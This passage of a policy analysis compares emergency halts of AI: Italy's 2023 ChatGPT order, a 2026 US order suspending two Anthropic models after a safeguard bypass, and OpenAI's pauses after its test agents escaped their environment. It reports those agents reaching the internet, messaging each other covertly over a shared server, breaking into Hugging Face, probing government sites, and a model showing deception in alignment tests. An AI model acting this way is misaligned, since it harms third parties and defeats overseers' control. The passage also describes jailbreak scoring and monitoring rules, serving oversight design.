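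Nobody had estimated the harm a halt would do either. Another post on the Nexa list, signed Carlo (2023) and apparently also written by Blengino, called urgent orders of this kind useless, ineffective and harmful to Italy. Italians, some of them paying subscribers, lost a service that people in neighbouring countries kept. The halt also could not remove their data from models that OpenAI had already trained. The claim that such orders are ineffective now looks wrong, however, because OpenAI changed the product within a month.

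Italy also acted alone. The Garante later explained in court that OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. No single country's authority was therefore in charge, and each had power over its own territory. Il Foglio (2023), an Italian newspaper, wrote that the order had reminded people that rules for AI already existed in data protection law. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states soon opened investigations. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force to coordinate them. Its report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views. If the Garante had waited for a common European position, OpenAI would have faced no deadline in the spring of 2023.

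### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and notified OpenAI of its charges in January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign, announcing the decision in December. The charges covered the missing legal basis for training, poor privacy information, the lack of age checks, and OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante or run the publicity campaign it had ordered in April 2023. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

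Rome's civil court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge, Damiana Colla, ruled only on which country's authority had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads on cases that cross borders. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before Stanzione's order. Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, when the Garante's case was already under way.

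Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, if a company sets up its main EU office while a case is open, the case passes to the authority in that country unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante replied that this applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones that ended before February 2024. Colla rejected the distinction. She noted that the opinion concerns "mainly" continuing breaches, which implies that it covers others too. She also reasoned that a court should not have to settle when a breach ended before it can tell which authority may investigate it.

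The full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland cannot, a company could escape responsibility for its launch by opening an office before any authority finishes its case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm instead expects the Irish regulator to take over the charges, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). By March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The Garante had not decided by then whether to appeal, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

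The fine came 19 months after the halt. If the Garante had finished in ten months, it would have decided before Ireland's recognition of OpenAI, and Colla's objection would not have applied. The judgment does not cover the 2023 halt, because OpenAI had sued only over the fine and the campaign. Colla also noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. Article 66 of the GDPR limits these to three months. The Garante could therefore halt ChatGPT again quickly, but a halt of more than three months would need support from Ireland or the European board.

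### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had issued a similar urgent order on 2 February 2023 against Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika. In January 2025 it restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026).

The DeepSeek case began much like ChatGPT's, but the restriction was still in force in March 2026, more than a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum blames the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for a meeting within four days. Published conditions can shorten a halt only if the company wants to come back. If it doesn't, a temporary order with no expiry date becomes an indefinite ban without a vote to make it permanent.

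## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

When Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in 2023, its own rules required a board vote within 30 days. The US Commerce Department's order restricting two Anthropic models, issued on Friday 12 June 2026, had no end date and did not need to be ratified. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide that night. Commerce let some American organisations use one of them again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June.

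### Mythos, and the executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous to release to the public. The companies, partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, were supposed to fix their own software before hackers found the flaws.

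*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the programme damaged trust. The government approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off access to a telecoms company when officials asked. But *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency controls even before the next model came out. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute.

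On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Developers could let officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Pillsbury (2026) notes that the order expressly did not create mandatory licensing or preclearance. It therefore gave officials no new power to recall a model that people were already using. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, but on 12 June the framework was not due for another seven weeks.

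### From the release to the shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had joined Anthropic's staff in attacking Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal bypass, a single method that gives access to a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

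Amazon's researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had led the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

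Digital Today reported that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials judged the evidence sufficient. About six senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, joined three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat, and Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it.

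President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic switched the models off about four and a half hours later. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m. the script received an error message with advice to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

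### What the two sides say about Friday

A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused, Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes, no earlier warning, and only verbal evidence.

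Much of this can be true at once, because more than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter. Officials could have spent hours pleading with a company that had received a 90-minute ultimatum. The accounts conflict about the morning. An official told Axios that the talks began early on Friday, while Anthropic's side says the first warning came with the deadline. A log of the calls would settle this, as one would have after the Eaton fire.

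The dispute over whether Amodei refused may depend on what "fix" meant. Anthropic spent part of the next two weeks training a better filter, so at one o'clock on Friday all it could do within 90 minutes was withdraw the models. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough to avoid the order. Amodei could have offered a weekend pause without conceding that the bypass was serious.

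Anthropic was right to complain that the letter did not explain the security concern, although the company already had Amazon's findings and had shown them to an outside expert. It did not have the government's reasons for thinking that these findings made the model too dangerous to sell.

### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American goods and technologies need an export licence. It can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs one. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they often precede public rules. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. Anthropic had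 to apply for a licence "until further notice" or risk criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in Ohio as much as to one in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a log-in check would not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own software. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. Officials had asked it to take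 the models down that afternoon, so they probably wanted the worldwide shutdown.

Commerce's legal authority for the order was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users receive only a model's output, never the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that opinions Commerce published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside export law. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that some members thought Commerce lacked this power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians.

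Commerce has some arguments on its side. A rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. Mayer Brown also accepts that public evidence supported the risk that foreign intelligence services would use such capable hacking tools. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later, which makes a ruling on the legal theory less likely. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore be just as unsure whether it is lawful.

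### What the evidence supported

Anthropic published its test results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. All eight other models that Anthropic tried also produced the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

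Anthropic had an interest in these results, and it is also the source for the account of CAISI's view. But independent specialists made the same argument within days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on Sunday 14 June. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the weakness Amazon had found, and that the order hurt people defending computer systems more than it hurt attackers. Some of them worked for companies that sell security tools, so they too had something to lose. Still, a specialist who thought Amazon's finding was dangerous would have had good professional reasons not to sign.

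The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of other parts of the department and named CAISI. This leaves open whether CAISI had examined the bypass before Lutnick signed. The NSA's review was a real check of the kind NRC staff skipped at Three Mile Island, but the NSA had wanted export controls before there was anything to review.

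Officials may also have had a motive unrelated to Amazon. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Their evidence is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but the trusted partners who used Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards. Concern about who those partners were also fits the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the bypass does.

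Even if Amazon's finding was minor, officials could not be sure of that on Friday. A serious bypass in a product open to hundreds of millions of people might have let criminals break into hospitals or banks, and no later order could have undone the damage. Anthropic had spent two months warning publicly that Mythos was dangerous. The halt was also easy to reverse, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days. Stamos, who opposed the order, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that few companies depended on Fable 5 yet. He thought the same order against Opus 4.8 would have brought down company systems around the world.

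The formula from the password case shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a serious bypass would do $1 billion of harm a day and a needless halt would cost $10 million a day, which puts the threshold for halting at about 1%. If officials saw a 5% chance on Friday that the bypass gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from other models, they should halt the models, because running them for another day would cost $50 million on average and halting them $9.5 million. If tests on rival models then brought the probability down to 0.5%, they should lift the order, because another day of suspension would cost almost $10 million on average and prevent $5 million of harm.

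The figures are invented, and the harm attributed to a halt leaves out the flaws that Mythos partners could not look for while the model was off. But by the same reasoning that supports acting on an unconfirmed report, officials should also test it quickly. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and published its conclusion on the night of the shutdown. Government testers could have repeated the comparison over a weekend if they had the staff, and a 72-hour order would have given them a reason to try. Officials could reply that one hole in the safeguards makes a larger one more likely, regardless of what the first lets people do. The best answer is that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5, though they had missed Amazon's method.

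### How officials organised the decision

No rule defined in advance what would lead the government to stop a model. An administration official told Axios afterwards that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release, but nobody had published a way to measure that level. Stamos contrasted this with the grounding of an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows which rule it has broken and what it must repair. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has great power over advanced AI and no standard for using it.

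The order came quickly, and it was clear who made the decision. The letter went out about a day after Jassy's warning, with the President's approval and one cabinet secretary's signature. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need the formal sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give export licences. Speed alone does not justify leaving out the other departments. The officials who protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors needed votes from two boards and still finished within a weekend. A rule could have let Lutnick sign on Friday and required other departments to confirm the order by Monday. Officials who had not spent Friday arguing with Amodei might then have asked why it covered Mythos 5.

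Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House put similar questions to Lutnick on 18 June. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether he followed the interagency and public-notice process the 2018 export law sets out for identifying emerging technologies. It also asks for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access, and the name of whoever would decide.

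The official reason for the order differed from the one officials gave in public. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter mentioned only the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, not cybersecurity. In public, officials talked about the bypass and Anthropic's attitude. This mismatch made it harder for Anthropic to know what to fix. It also strengthened the suspicion, which Stamos called the less charitable reading, that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The White House denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. A court would have had to judge the order on reasons that may not have been the main ones.

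Officials had no communication protocol either. Sacks explained the order on social media, unnamed officials briefed reporters, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The order's text became public only on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. Anthropic posted its objections on Friday night, which gave customers an explanation but irritated the administration. Allied countries had no agreed channel for learning why they had lost the models. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for Europe to stop relying on American AI. Hendrix notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) that a week before the letter, the administration had issued a memorandum insisting that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Allied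 governments that had been using Mythos to protect their own systems now had reason to want the same assurance.

### Lifting the order in two steps

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and Sacks wrote that the matter "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts think are impossible for any current model. Stamos said on Tuesday that the company had no idea what would satisfy the government.

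On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations on an attached list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions benefited. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Releasing the less protected model first made sense if the danger lay in who used it, because officials had checked these organisations. Officials could have taken this useful intermediate step two weeks earlier, since most of the Glasswing partners had already been through government review.

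Lutnick lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

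The models were offline for 18 days. Unlike the Italian authority, Commerce had published no conditions for lifting its halt. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, so it had reason to hurry even without a list of conditions. But without conditions set in advance, officials could widen their demands during the talks. Commerce issued the order over a bypass in one model, and the resolution included commitments about future models. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, says the department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols.

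Officials held their decision for more than two weeks against opposition from security experts, members of Congress and a company valued at over $900 billion. They changed it in writing and gave reasons. But they had set no procedure for changing it, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met a standard or just made enough concessions. The strongest evidence that the bypass was minor had been available on the first night, and by 30 June mainly the filter and Anthropic's promises had changed.

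The episode strengthened the government's position with other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and Sam Altman said this was not the best process. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. The framework is voluntary by its own terms, but a developer that ignores it may now expect a letter like Lutnick's. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Spencer Fane describes the withdrawal as ending the immediate crisis but leaving the policy unsettled.

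### A scale for judging bypasses

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass, or "jailbreak". It worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft scale with four criteria, which it published on 30 June.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
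| Breadth | It helps with a narrow target | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score near the bottom for capability gain and breadth. If the NSA had scored it too, the argument on Friday afternoon could have been about whether eight other models really produced the same result, which testers can check. That would have been more useful than debating whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

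The draft leaves out how to combine the scores. If each criterion runs from 1 to 5, a bypass that enables almost every kind of attack, but that only a skilled team could find and use, might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. A moderate bypass might score 3 on everything. Both average 3, but the government should worry far more about the first, because foreign intelligence services have skilled teams. Officials would need to agree on a rule for such cases beforehand, perhaps by treating a high capability gain as serious whatever the other scores.

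The draft scale measures how much capability a bypass adds to existing tools. If every developer releases stronger models, a bypass of any one of them adds less to what attackers already have, so its score falls while the total danger rises. Anthropic's defence in June depended on the same comparison with existing tools. That comparison is right for deciding whether to withdraw one product, because removing Fable 5 does little good if attackers can use GPT-5.5 for the same work. But a regulator also needs to judge whether the models as a group have become too dangerous, and the draft scale does not measure that.

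Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as their severity is confirmed, and to have a team watching for reports around the clock. It also offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. These commitments make the government and the company more likely to have seen the same evidence before their next dispute. The outline does not specify who would decide if they still disagree about a score, or at what score a government should halt a model.

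## OpenAI's training pauses after the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The US government had ordered Anthropic to act a month earlier, but this time OpenAI halted its own work. It paused part of its training during the summer, paused again in September, and gave up a release planned for October. Each step set OpenAI back, so the episode is unusually direct evidence of whether a developer can stop itself and keep to the decision.

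### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI published the fullest account on 26 August, in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a shared server to exchange messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should have had no access. The managers who led the July response did not know this.

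A second chance came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and brought it down. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the firm that makes the software. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board or what communication between agents might mean.

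Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's responders to stop the test. On 20 July they found credentials that matched those Hugging Face knew the intruder had taken. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, eight weeks after the first team had seen something wrong.

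Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model mainly responsible for the breach, and with closely related models, had ended. But OpenAI did not stop the last training and use of that model until 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, it found and shut down one more version.

One team saw the signs in May, but the news got lost. The failure looks worse because, by the alarm of 27 June, a second group had identified the message board and decided that the test could go on. This mistake is easy to make in tests of hacking ability, because a working test would also set off alarms about hacking. OpenAI has not explained why neither group's knowledge reached the people in charge on 5 July. At Three Mile Island, an engineer's message that the hydrogen bubble held no excess oxygen got lost in much the same way, and the people making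 decisions there also did not know that anyone had the answer.

### The August pause

OpenAI halted work for two separate reasons. The first was the break-in, after which the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. The second was Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the break-in. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause on any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

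OpenAI disclosed the wider pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The company did not answer reporters who asked when the two weeks had begun, according to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper. OpenAI described the two-week halt in the past tense, so its length was never a public commitment.

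Altman told journalists that no single event had led to the pause. He described a build-up of research results showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 杨 also quotes Mia Glaese, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that the company was still far from getting everything back to normal. Executives did not estimate how long the delay would last. On 26 August the largest training run was still on hold.

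### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that day that Altman had talked to staff about a joint voluntary pause with rival companies.

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. At the Department of Education, agents had found and used access keys but collected only public data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents had taken public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. Both agencies said they had found no harm. Transluce, a firm that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had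 also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed Transluce's claim.

Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, suggested he planned no crackdown and told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

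In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The newspaper described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

On 23 October OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes new barriers around its models and includes a section on resuming frontier training. If training restarted around then, the second pause lasted roughly four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

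### Who decided

OpenAI's accounts describe what the company did in detail, and they are much vaguer about who chose to do it.

| Decision | Date (2026) | Decision-maker, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Let the test continue after an alarm | 27 June | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| Restart tests on the rebuilt server | 7 July | Unnamed |
| Stop the test after the second alarm | 19 July | Responders |
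| Disclose the incident | 21 July | Unnamed |
| End training of the research model | 25 July | Unnamed |
| Pause Astra work that fell short on security | 7 August | Unnamed |
| Pause reinforcement learning and hold the largest run | Announced 18 August | Unnamed, though Altman explained it to journalists |
| Pause training a second time | 25 September | Unnamed |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the critical level, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The board set up the committee in 2024, after Altman's return, and it can halt a release. The August and September pauses concerned training rather than releases, so the framework suggests that the company's leadership decided them.

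OpenAI said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and how much they were slowing research (OpenAI (2026)). Three days later it told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. On 28 July it promised to take the finished review to the committee and the advisory group. None of these accounts mentions a vote, a request for a pause or a condition for ending one.

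The committee may have followed everything closely and agreed with the managers, and so had nothing to vote on. If so, the pause didn't test the case for having a committee. An independent body matters most when it wants to stop and the managers want to continue, and there is no published record of such a disagreement in these months. If OpenAI had announced that the committee had voted to confirm the pause and would vote again before it was lifted, outsiders would at least have known that someone other than the managers could keep it in force.

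### Triggers and exit tests

Only the Astra decision followed from a rule that OpenAI had written beforehand. The framework, which dates from December 2023, treats a model as critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place for such a model during development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company slowed Astra's development for this reason. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, instead of waiting for proof, which is the right standard when the harm might be irreversible.

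Critics thought the trigger should have worked earlier. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in late July that safety experts saw the break-in itself as evidence of critical capability, since the agents had attacked a real company's systems without anyone directing them. OpenAI could answer that one intrusion does not show the ability to break into many hardened systems, which is one way to meet the definition. But another way is to carry out a novel attack from start to finish on a hardened target, and the July agents came close enough to doing so that the company should have published its reasoning.

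Neither training pause had such a trigger. Altman attributed the first to a build-up of worrying results. That may well be honest, but no outsider could have used it to predict the pause or to complain if the pause had never happened. The September pause came a few hours after a disclosure, and OpenAI has published no rule that made that disclosure a reason to stop.

OpenAI's conditions for ending the pauses were even weaker. In August it said it would validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. In September it said it would resume when confident. Neither statement names a measurement, a score or a person who has to be satisfied, so nobody else could check whether the conditions had been met. By contrast, the Italian regulator gave OpenAI seven conditions in 2023, and anyone could check most of them by opening a website. OpenAI met them in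 under three weeks.

The lack of a precise test was defensible in August. Nobody had faced this kind of incident before, and a test written in a hurry might have measured the wrong thing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework during the pause because most of it dated from a time when the dangers were theoretical. The lack of a precise test was harder to defend in September, after OpenAI had spent two months on the problem. It could have promised, for instance, to give an outside team a fixed number of days to try to get an agent out of the new environment, and to restart the count if the team succeeded.

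OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the second pause began, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aircraft makers and nuclear operators already prepare. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and its own guidelines as early.

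### The new rules for alarms and shutdowns

The August technical report describes a central procedure for incidents in which a model misbehaves, which OpenAI was still writing when the report came out. The procedure adds to an existing response plan. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a barrier or to coordinate with other agents without permission, as well as which teams respond, who can stop the work, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart. All of this was unclear in June and July. OpenAI has not published the job titles, so outsiders cannot tell whether the person who approves a restart is independent of the team waiting to resume its research.

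Under the new monitoring rules, other AI systems examine a model's reasoning and actions and pass suspicious cases to more powerful checkers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work, so a serious case should lead to a halt in about an hour. In July the agents took under 13 hours to go from first running code on one Hugging Face machine to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

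The change in the default matters more than the speed. When the alarm arrived on 27 June, people investigated it promptly, and the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the August rule, if the alarm counted as serious, they would have had to prove it false to continue the test, which was impossible because the alarm was true.

The formula from the password case supports a default of this kind. Suppose that pausing a test for an hour costs OpenAI $10,000 and that letting a real escape continue does $10 million of harm. The threshold for pausing is

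10,000 / (10,000 + 10,000,000), or about 0.1%.

In an invented example, one serious alarm in 200 is real, pausing for a false alarm costs $10,000, and ignoring a real one causes $10 million in harm. Pausing then costs $9,950 on average and carrying on costs $50,000. Counting all the harm, pausing is cheaper whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 0.1%. But most of the harm would fall on a company like Hugging Face. If only $500,000 of it came back to OpenAI, a manager who counted only the company's own losses would put the threshold at about 2% and leave the test running. The same kind of gap exists for any developer whose mistakes harm other people, and a fixed rule stops tired staff from setting the threshold in their own favour in the middle of the night.

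OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the July activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after studying this incident and improving its checks for this kind of behaviour, so the next incident will be a harder test. The monitors also existed before July, but Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that the company had not applied them to this evaluation because it had underestimated the model.

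The August rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For Astra, they covered every use with tools. They did not cover training without tools or work with weaker models. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so managers will be tempted to cut back on it. By 18 November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

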